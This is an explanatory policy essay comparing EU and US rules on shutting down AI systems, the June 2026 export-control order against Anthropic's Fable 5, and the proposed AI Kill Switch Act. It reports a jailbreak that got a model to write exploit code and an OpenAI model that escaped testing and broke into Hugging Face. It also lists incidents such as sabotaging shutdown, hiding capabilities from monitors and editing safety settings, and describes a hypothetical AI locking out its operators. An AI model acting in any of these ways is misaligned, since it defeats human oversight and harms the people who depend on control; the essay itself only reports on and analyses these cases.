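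The duty to suspend covers use that follows the instructions. Use outside them is already a breach, because deployers must take measures to follow them. When a deployer has to stop therefore depends on how precise the instructions are. If a provider writes that it tested a farm robot in rain and that the robot must not be used in snow, the farmer has to stop it when snow falls, but if the provider mentions only "normal weather", the farmer has to judge whether sleet is a risk.

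When a provider has reason to think that its system does not conform to the Act, the European Commission's *Article 20* requires it to "immediately take the necessary corrective actions" to bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate". Disabling stops a system that is already in use, while withdrawal only keeps further copies off the market.

This article treats restoration and shutdown as alternatives. A reactor's operator has to shut it down when the time for repair runs out, whereas an AI provider has to act immediately but has no deadline for finishing the repair and no explicit duty to disable the system if the repair fails. Regulators could reasonably argue that disabling the system is the only "appropriate" action after a failed repair, but a provider could reply that another repair attempt is also a corrective action.

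The trigger also differs from the shutdown rule's. A system can leave its tested parameters and still conform to the Act, for example when a hospital buys a scanner that the provider never tested. A system that works properly can also fail to conform because its paperwork is missing.

Suppose 100 hospitals use the same scan-reading model after August 2028, and its provider has declared that it finds 90 per cent of tumours. An audit at one hospital shows that it now finds only 80 per cent. That hospital suspends the model and tells the provider and the authorities. The provider starts retraining the model the same day and, because it has reason to think the model no longer conforms, informs the other 99 hospitals. This warning probably gives them reason to suspect a risk, in which case they would have to suspend the model too. The Act can therefore lead to a shutdown at all 100 hospitals,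 but only if the audit happens, the provider sends a clear warning and each hospital recognises that it must suspend the model. The Act does not specify what evidence a hospital needs before switching the model back on.

Deployers must keep any of the system's automatic logs they control for at least six months. This would help an operator show when the system began to depart from its tested parameters, and would avoid data losses like that of the NHS trust whose monitoring platform deleted its raw data after 30 days. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial law.

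Article 26 contains one duty to stop that is tied to a deadline in hours. It applies to police who use AI to identify a suspect from recorded images. They must request authorisation no later than 48 hours after using the system, unless they are using it to make the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop that use immediately and delete the linked personal data. The duty to stop arises from a lack of permission rather than a fault, but it shows that EU legislators can combine a deadline, a mandatory stop and a duty to undo some of what the system has done.

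### Machines that learn

From 20 January 2027, machines newly placed on the EU market must comply with the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation. It covers machines such as factory robots and driverless warehouse trucks, but excludes cars, aircraft, seagoing ships and military equipment. The manufacturer must meet its safety requirements.

The manufacturer must establish the limits of the machine's safety functions during its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operator may change the machine's settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A control system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" must also not take the machine beyond its "defined task and movement space". People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

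The warehouse robot that needed 3.2 metres to stop safely for someone walking towards it might learn that it can deliver more boxes by passing people at two metres. The manufacturer has to design the control system so that the robot cannot adopt this rule, however much it would speed up deliveries. The robot can still learn to adjust its route as long as it keeps the fixed distance.

A model with frozen weights does not evolve after sale, so its manufacturer might argue that the extra requirements for self-evolving systems do not apply. The general requirements on stopping still would, and they are much more detailed than Article 14 of the AI Act:

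- Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command, and the stop control has priority over the start controls.
- Most machines need an emergency stop that is available in every operating mode. Releasing it must not restart the machine.
- Stop controls must also stop related equipment if that equipment would be dangerous on its own. If a robot arm feeds a press, for example, stopping the arm may have to stop the press.
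- A fault in the control system, or an interruption in the power supply or communications, must not create a hazard.

The emergency stop must act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and a machine needs one only if it would reduce the risk. These conditions account for machines that would be dangerous to stop abruptly. Unlike Article 14, the regulation also requires that emergency stops back up other safeguards rather than replace them.

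When a driverless mobile machine needs remote supervision, the supervisor may only stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The supervisor may do so only while the machine's protective devices are working and the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or through cameras. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervision function is off. Its own control system still has to perform its safety functions, so safety does not depend on the supervisor's reaction time.

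Remote-controlled machines must stop automatically and immediately if they receive a stop signal, if the driver loses control or if the system detects a fault in a safety-related part. They must also stop if no validation signal arrives "within a specified time". This last requirement is for a watchdog timer, and the manufacturer chooses its time limit. At 2 metres per second, a machine travels one metre before it starts to brake if the limit is half a second, and ten metres if it is five seconds.

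The Machinery Regulation covers limits, detection, the means of stopping and the safe state, but has little on restoration. Restarting generally requires someone to operate a control deliberately, but that person does not have to show that the fault has gone. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this creates no hazard.

Manufacturers must ensure that a machine can identify its safety-critical software at any time, so that an operator can check whether it still runs the tested version. Self-evolving systems must also allow data on safety-related decisions made by software to be stored for a year. If a machine-learning system performs a safety function and continues to evolve, an outside body must assess it before sale.

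Under the Omnibus, Articles 14, 15, 20 and 26 of the AI Act will no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's rules on high-risk systems, including human oversight and robustness, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council left Article 20 off the list of provisions to carry over, although the Machinery Regulation has its own duty for manufacturers to correct, withdraw or recall products. They also left off Article 26, which includes the deployer's duty to suspend use.

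The Machinery Regulation has no harmonised standards on AI yet, according to EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks. Such standards give manufacturers technical instructions, and a machine that meets them counts as complying with the law. In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act, but delays to those standards were one reason for the Omnibus. The safety requirements apply even without harmonised standards, so in January 2027 a manufacturer may have to decide for itself what a "defined task and movement space" means for a robot that learns.

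### Kill functionality for trading algorithms

Since January 2018, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders at every trading venue they use. The regulation's term for this is "kill functionality". The requirement applies whether the algorithm is a trained model or simple conventional code.

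The firm must know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so it can cancel one algorithm's orders without stopping the rest. Its compliance staff must have access to the kill functionality or be in direct contact at all times with someone who has it. This reduces the chance that the only people able to stop the system are traders who are losing money and hope to win it back.

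Before using an algorithm, the firm must set limits on the number of instruments it trades and venues it uses, the price, value and number of its orders, and its positions. It must also stress-test its systems at twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. If its peak was 10,000 messages a second, it must test at 20,000. This gives a numerical tested limit, but the firm has no explicit duty to stop trading if the volume reaches 25,000.

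One duty does require an automatic stop. Firms must count how many times an algorithm has applied the same strategy. After a number of repetitions that the firm chooses, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated staff member turns it back on. Such a limit might have stopped the repeated orders from Knight Capital's router.

Firms must monitor trading in real time, and alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. Knight could still have lost $10 million before an alert that met this deadline. Automatic limits on orders do more than alerts to contain fast losses.

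After an alert, the firm must take remedial action as soon as possible, including an "orderly withdrawal from the market" where necessary. It must also be able to shut down the algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions. These duties matter because the kill functionality does not deal with shares the firm has already bought.

The regulation therefore covers every part of the shutdown rule except the time limit and the evidence needed for restoration. It does not require staff to run a specified test before turning an algorithm back on. As with reactors, regulators could write such detailed duties partly because all these systems do the same kind of work.

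### Weapons and federal agencies

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapon systems. It binds the department and its programmes, so it affects manufacturers mainly through the department's contracts and approvals. The January 2023 version requires a weapon to complete an engagement within a timeframe, geographic area and other constraints that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

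Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to attack a radar within 20 minutes and inside a square ten kilometres wide. If the drone has not found the radar after 20 minutes, it must abandon the attack or request instructions from the operator. If the enemy is jamming its radio link, it cannot reach the operator, so it must abandon the attack.

The directive is unusual because the weapon itself has to act when it reaches a limit. Those limits come from the mission and could be wider than the conditions in which the department tested the weapon. A separate requirement for realistic testing partly closes that gap, and the department must retest changed software to check that its safety features still work. The operator can extend the engagement with new input, but that input does not show that the weapon is working properly.

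The safe state only ends the engagement, so the drone's designers must also decide whether it then returns, lands or destroys itself. Operators also need clear procedures for switching the system's functions on and off.

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for civilian agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI before use, monitor it for changes in the system or its surroundings, and, when practicable, ensure that it has a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm.

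Agencies had 365 days to put these practices in place and must discontinue high-impact AI that does not comply. Failure to follow the practices triggers this duty, so an agency that tests and monitors a model properly could comply even while the model drifts, although its monitoring should then lead it to act. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice in a particular case, for example if following it would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The memorandum sets no fixed deadline for repairing a drifting model.

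### California's vetoed bill and Montana's reduced duty

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which contained a much broader duty. The bill covered AI models whose training used more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost over $100 million. Before starting to train one, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the model's training, the model itself and all versions derived from it, as long as the developer controlled them. The definition excluded copies that other people had downloaded, which the developer would have been unable to shut down.

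Developers would also have had to describe in detail the conditions under which they would order a full shutdown, taking into account possible disruption to critical infrastructure. They would have committed to these conditions in advance, but would have chosen them themselves. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed a way to shut down the resources that a customer used to train or run models.

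Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it selected models by their size and cost instead of by whether people used them in risky settings. His argument is partly consistent with the shutdown rule, because a small model in a hospital can leave its tested parameters just as a large one can. But a developer often cannot know every setting in which customers will use a general-purpose model, so a duty based only on settings could miss dangers that come from the model itself. A narrower California law, Senate Bill 53 of 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents but does not require a full-shutdown capability. The idea of requiring one returned at federal level in July 2026 with the AI Kill Switch Act.

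Montana's legislature removed a shutdown duty from the Right to Compute Act before passing it in 2025. The bill as introduced would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure, such as a power plant, to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". Each year, they would also have had to test a fallback plan for running the facility without the AI.

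The enacted version requires only that the operator develop a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system, taking into account guidance such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Descriptions of the law that mention a mandatory shutdown are based on the bill as introduced. The act's main purpose is to protect the private use of computing resources, and the state can restrict lawful use only if the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

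A power company whose AI had no working off switch would have broken the law under the original text. Under the final text, it could comply by having a reasonable policy that considered the guidance, even if it had never practised returning control to humans.

NIST's framework is voluntary. In MANAGE 2.4, it recommends that organisations have mechanisms, with clear responsibilities, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. A power company in Montana has to consider such guidance when it writes its policy, but does not have to adopt it.

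### How the rules compare

The table shows what each rule contains. The AI Act's articles apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

| Rule | Trigger | Who acts | Restoration | State to reach | Limits set in advance | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseer's judgment | Provider supplies the means, overseer stops the system | Not mentioned | Halt in a safe state | None | None |
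| AI Act, Article 15 | None | Provider | Not mentioned | None | Declared accuracy | None |
| AI Act, Article 20 | Reason to think the system does not conform | Provider | An alternative to stopping | Corrected, withdrawn, disabled or recalled | None | Must act immediately; no deadline for repair |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Reason to think that instructed use may create a risk | Deployer | Not mentioned | Use suspended | Those in the provider's instructions | None for repair |
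| Machinery Regulation (from January 2027) | Stop command, fault or lost signal | Manufacturer supplies the means; machine or person stops it | Deliberate restart, with no test specified | Safe stop or safe position | Safety functions, task and movement space | Signal timeout for remote-controlled machines |
| Delegated Regulation 2017/589 | Emergency, alert or preset limit | Trading firm or its automatic controls | Staff re-enable the system, with no test specified | Orders cancelled, orderly shutdown | Trading limits | Alerts within 5 seconds; none for repair |
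| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Weapon cannot complete the engagement as intended | Weapon | Further input from the operator | Engagement ended | Time, area and other constraints of the mission | Timeframe of the engagement |
| M-25-21 | Failure to follow minimum practices | Federal agency | Return to compliance | Use discontinued | None | 365 days to adopt the practices |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Conditions chosen by the developer | Developer | Not mentioned | Training and controlled models stopped | None | Shutdown "promptly" |
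| Montana bill as introduced | None | Infrastructure operator | Not mentioned | Human control | None | "Reasonable amount of time" to regain control |
| Montana act as passed | None | Infrastructure operator | Not mentioned | None | None | None |
| NIST MANAGE 2.4 (voluntary) | Results inconsistent with intended use | Organisation using the framework | Not mentioned | System superseded, disengaged or deactivated | Intended use | None |

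Very few of these rules require anyone to define limits supported by testing. Article 15 requires this for accuracy, and the trading regulation combines preset limits with stress tests. The Machinery Regulation relies on the manufacturer's risk assessment, and Directive 3000.09 relies on the commander's intentions.

No rule in the table sets a time limit for restoring a system. The existing deadlines cover alerts, lost signals, a weapon's mission or an agency's paperwork, so an operator could meet all of them and still run a drifting model for months while trying to repair it. Legislators could require each provider to propose a time limit for its own system, with evidence, and have a regulator approve it before the system goes into use, as the NRC does for reactors.

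## Government power to order a shutdown

A shutdown order is a legally binding instruction from a public authority to stop or restrict an AI system, so a company that receives one can no longer choose not to use its shutdown mechanism. In June 2026, the US government issued one under an export law against two of the most capable models then in use.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems.

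Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

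The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Using it, they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), however, says that the letter contained no details of the security concern, that the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

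Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, the order barely reduced what attackers could do. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But it also reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

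Whether Fable 5 had left its tested parameters depends on where the limit was, and the government had never set one. Before the release, testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic had warned publicly that narrower jailbreaks were likely, so a narrow one was within what the tests had led it to expect. On that view, the order was a false trip. If Sacks was right about the danger, however, the safeguards had failed at their main task.

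### Export law as an off switch

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect at once and requires no public consultation. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. They normally concern particular customers, and no earlier order had covered every foreign national in the world.

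Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, published a detailed criticism, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, three days after the order. He found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear, and distinguished three things that Commerce might be controlling.

The controlled item could be the model's weights. These fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a question, so a control on them would affect only foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to repair the fault. The controlled item could also be dangerous outputs. Export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. That would justify blocking those outputs, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not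 block them. The broadest reading covers any use of the running model. Rozenshtein doubted that remote use is an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, made the legal basis look weaker. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also cited a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

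For foreigners inside the United States, the government had to show that letting someone use a model "releases" its technology to them. A user gets answers to questions but never sees the weights or the source code. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can ask a model millions of questions and train a copy on the answers, which is called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from the version that runs on a computer, but export rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It is hard to see why the possibility of copying should matter more for a model.

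Rozenshtein's main complaint, which would stand even if Commerce won all of these arguments, was that export law let the government stop the models but set no standard for when to do so. Rozenshtein called the result a "standardless export letter" that rested on disputed facts and personal conflicts, and argued that Congress would have to write a proper framework if the government wanted to switch models on and off.

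Legion LegalTech, a US legal-technology company and Anthropic customer, brought the legal challenge on 23 June, asking a federal court to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). Anthropic had said that it disagreed with the order but would comply, and it spent those weeks negotiating.

### How the order ended

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day.

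In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time and sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Test results supported the restoration, but the two sides had not agreed on a pass mark beforehand, so Anthropic could not know on 12 June what it would have to show to have its models restored.

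Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It presents these commitments as an extension of work it had been doing for nearly two years. But they go well beyond repairing one fault, and a company whose newest products are off the market would find it hard to refuse such requests.

Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. No law required such approval, but for 18 days Anthropic was subject to a licensing system with no published conditions. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* reports that ten days before the order, the White House had chosen voluntary pre-release reviews of models and disclaimed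 mandatory licensing.

### The AI Kill Switch Act: who has to comply

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to replace this improvised approach. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites two incidents that prompted the bill. One was the June order, which the sponsors describe as an awkward use of export law. In the other, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

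The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to companies that operate an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at US cloud prices, and offer that system to others, for example through a hosted service. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in total from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency, would revise the definitions every year.

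The revenue condition could leave out the newest models. If each model counts as a separate technology, Fable 5 would have been outside the law in June 2026 because it had earned nothing in 2025. If all of a company's models count as one technology, the leading developers would probably meet the condition easily. The text is unclear on this point, although the Secretary could settle it by rule. A company that used its models only internally would be outside the law, however capable the models were.

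Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary must also consider requiring a graduated set of measures for cases where there is evidence of a credible risk:

- slowing the system, or limiting its users or computing power
- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities
- suspending it
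- shutting it down
- moving work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version

The Secretary has to take into account that such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure, but does not have to adopt any of them.

One clause weakens the duty considerably by providing that a technical defect is not a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company that learns its off switch does not work could therefore lawfully run the system for another month before fixing it. A reactor's crew gets only three days to repair a cooling train, even when a second one is working.

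### What counts as a covered incident

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
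- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions without permission or gaining access to its own weights

None of these refers to the conditions in which anyone tested the system. The bill and the shutdown rule therefore often give different answers:

| Event | Departure from tested parameters? | Covered incident? |
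|---|---|---|
| A hospital uses a general-purpose model to read scans, a task for which nobody has tested it | Yes | Not unless it causes 10 deaths or $100 million of damage |
| A monitor shows that a model's accuracy has fallen below its tested level | Yes | Not unless it causes damage on that scale |
| A provider installs an untested version, and it works well | Yes | No |
| A model makes a rare error of a kind found in testing, and the error costs $150 million | No | Yes |
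| An agent changes a safety setting without permission, and no harm follows | Usually | Yes |

The bill's triggers can come too late or too early. The government would have to wait for 10 deaths before ordering the shutdown of a system that is slowly getting worse, but it could issue an order to an agent's maker the same day the agent edited one safety setting. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) defines such switches as a means of stopping processes believed to contribute to an "ongoing harmful or unwanted event". The bill is designed for that kind of emergency, while the shutdown rule is meant to apply earlier, when the only problem is that the evidence of safety no longer applies.

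Some supporters describe a broader power than the bill contains. The sponsors' announcement refers to ordering the shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", and one group supporting the bill refers to a system that poses a credible risk of such harm. In the bill, "credible risk" appears only in the passage on graduated measures, and the power to issue an order depends on an incident having already happened.

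Neither of the incidents behind the bill clearly fits its terms, though the sponsors also say that it addresses both. Fable 5 had caused no known deaths or damage by 12 June and had not resisted shutdown, so the government would have had to argue that a jailbroken model was pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test, and OpenAI could have claimed the bill's exclusion for anything that happens during red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a system to find its weaknesses) or "other structured testing". The government would have had a good answer, since a test is no longer controlled once the model is inside another company's computers, but its lawyers would have had to argue this during an emergency.

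### The order, the appeal and the fines

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The action ordered would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would then have to preserve the weights and operating records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would check compliance by audit, inspection or telemetry and report to Congress.

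A company would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider it, but the order would remain in force in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as refusal. A company that used its full 48 hours might therefore have no answer until a week after the order arrived. The company would also have 60 days from the order's issue to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The bill sets no deadline for the court.

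It also sets no end date for the order and no test for lifting it. A company could repair the fault, prove the repair and still depend on the Secretary's willingness to let it restart, as Anthropic depended on Commerce in June. The nuclear regulator also decides when a reactor that has exceeded a safety limit may restart, but the licence states the limit, so the operator at least knows what it has to restore.

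The fines are up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A company that earns $500 million a year from its models takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher maximum fine is nearly 15 times its daily revenue. For a company that earns $50 billion a year, the same fine is about 15 per cent of daily revenue, and the company could make money by ignoring the order. Against such a company, the government would rely mainly on a separate clause that lets the Attorney General seek a court order, because a judge can punish disobedience of that order as contempt.

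The bill had not become law by early December 2026. A separate Senate proposal got no further after opponents blocked it in September.

### A court first, or a court afterwards

Anthropic told the government in June that it supported a power to block unsafe models if the process was transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill before Congress.

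The test is narrower than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act in most respects, but it is broader in one, because the government could act against a model that was about to cause a disaster without waiting for an incident. It would first have to convince a judge that the risk was catastrophic. On Anthropic's evidence, the Fable 5 order would almost certainly have failed, because Haiku 4.5 could produce the same exploit and a judge would have questioned whether producing it made a model a catastrophic risk. A drifting hospital model would not meet the test even if it killed several patients a month.

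Going to court can be quick, since US judges can issue a temporary restraining order on the day the government asks for one. If they do so without hearing the other side, the order normally expires after 14 days unless they extend it. The June order lasted 18 days, and the government did not have to defend it before a judge in that time.

Legislators could combine the two approaches by letting officials stop a system immediately but making the order expire after, say, seven days unless a court confirms it. Under such a rule, Commerce would have had to produce its evidence on Fable 5 by 19 June. The rule would protect the public from a dangerous system during that week and limit the company's loss from a mistaken order to a week's business.

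### California, the United Kingdom and the European Union

California's governor vetoed a bill containing a full-shutdown requirement in 2024, but on 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations for mandatory safety standards and oversight, which include baseline standards set by the state and would allow emergency shutdowns. The recommendations are not yet binding. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI commentary for company risk officers, objects that the Californian and federal proposals assume someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe but do not define what would count as evidence of one.

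A California order could have effects far outside the state, because several leading developers have their headquarters there. A developer that could not separate users in California from others might have to withdraw a model everywhere, as Anthropic did in June. Federal law could also remove the state's power before the state used it. The draft that Anthropic circulated would have overridden some state laws, though the company said it would rewrite that wording.

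Supporters of a kill switch in the United Kingdom tried to add one to legislation by amendment, but the government rejected the idea in September. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported the decision under a headline that gives the main objection, that Britain would still face "super intelligences created in the US". The objection is reasonable if the switch is meant to protect against a runaway system, because a minister in London cannot stop servers in Virginia. It is weaker for harms inside Britain, where the government could order data centres to stop running copies of a model, or hospitals to stop using one that has begun to miss tumours, wherever the developer is based.

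The European Union regulates access to its market. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model and, under Article 93, request that the provider comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make any resulting promises legally binding. A provider that does not comply faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

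The fine rises with the company's turnover, which avoids the problem with the American bill's fixed sums. A provider with €50 billion in turnover could owe €1.5 billion. But the procedure is better suited to a dispute lasting months than to an emergency lasting hours. A provider can also comply by withdrawing the model from Europe while running it everywhere else. That would be enough to protect Europeans from an unsafe medical chatbot, but it would do little about an agent that attacks European power companies from servers on another continent.

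### Why a government might need the power

Without a government power to order a shutdown, the company that profits from a system decides when to stop it, even though most of the harm may fall on other people. Suppose a faulty model may cause $1 billion of damage in the next day, and the company would bear a tenth of this through claims and lost business. Stopping the model would cost the company $20 million and its customers another $60 million. Counting everyone's losses, the company should stop the model if the probability of the damage is above 8 per cent. But the company counts only its own losses, so it waits until the probability is above 20 per cent. When the probability is between 8 and 20 per cent, a government order to stop the model would reduce the total expected loss.

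The same figures are a reason for caution, because officials who counted the company's $20 million but left out the customers' $60 million would stop the model at a probability of only 2 per cent. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, argues that the June order hurt the people who defend computer networks, although the government meant it to stop attackers.

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act also argue that the largest developers' ability to stop their own systems should be established before an emergency, since no American law guarantees it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, one of the groups behind the bill, adds that reliable shutdown controls let companies move faster, because customers will trust an agent that its developer can stop. If he is right, many companies will build the controls without being required to. The law would then matter mainly for companies that see no commercial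 benefit in the controls, and it would have to cover companies with less than $500 million in revenue to reach some of those most likely to go without them.

The sponsors cite a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, but that support does not establish who should control it. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write that the public is frightened after a series of incidents in the summer of 2026, and that six in ten American adults see at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. But Klaassen and Frazier consider it dangerously unclear who would use a shutdown switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified.

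### Can officials tell when to stop a system?

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* criticizes the June order on the grounds that all software has vulnerabilities that need patching, and asks whether the government can now shut down a laboratory's model whenever somebody reports one. Anthropic similarly objected that no developer could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a shutdown.

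Even careful officials would make many mistakes if real emergencies are rare. Suppose that the government receives 200 alarming reports about AI systems in a year, and that two describe real emergencies. Its experts recognise nine in ten of the real ones and wrongly order a shutdown in one in 20 of the others. They would issue about 12 orders a year, and ten of them would be mistaken. Now suppose that a judge with independent technical advice reviews each order, and upholds nine in ten of the justified orders but only one in ten of the mistaken ones:

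| | Officials alone | Officials and a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Justified orders a year | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Mistaken orders a year | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| Emergencies missed | One every 5 years | One every 2.6 years |

These figures are invented, but they show why the argument over courts matters. The judge prevents nine-tenths of the mistaken shutdowns but nearly doubles the number of missed emergencies. If a missed emergency could kill thousands of people, the extra mistaken shutdowns that occur without a judge may be worth accepting, particularly if they are short. The benefit of having a judge also depends on independent advice, because a court that hears only from the government's experts will tend to repeat their errors, much as a monitor built from the same model repeats that model's errors.

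Clearer triggers would reduce mistakes at the first stage. After the June order, Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, began drafting a scale to score jailbreaks on four measures: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. The companies that sell the models are writing the scale, so a regulator should check it before relying on it. Still, if a threshold were published, officials would have to explain an order in terms that outsiders could test, and a company would know what result it had to achieve to end the order.

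### Whether an order would work

President Trump has said the United States will "always have something to stop them", Axios reported. But a shutdown order normally works because a company obeys it and still controls the system. Fines would be useless against a rogue AI that had changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its operators, a hypothetical case described in the Washington Examiner.

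The government would then have to act on the hardware. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether American authorities could cut the electricity, and concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so fast enough. Officials might not be able to find the machines. If they did, the data centre could keep running on its own generators, as data centres did in two recent events when they lost grid power. If a company refused to cooperate, the government would realistically have to go to court, with control of the power grid as a weak backstop. The paper criticises current proposals for concentrating on who decides to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

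National borders also limit an order. One of the models that matched Fable 5 on the Amazon tasks was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and a letter to Anthropic had no effect on it. An order against one country's models could push users towards foreign models that its government cannot stop. National powers are still useful, since a company's most capable model may be months ahead of anything else. But that advantage is temporary, so officials should ask before each order what attackers could use instead.

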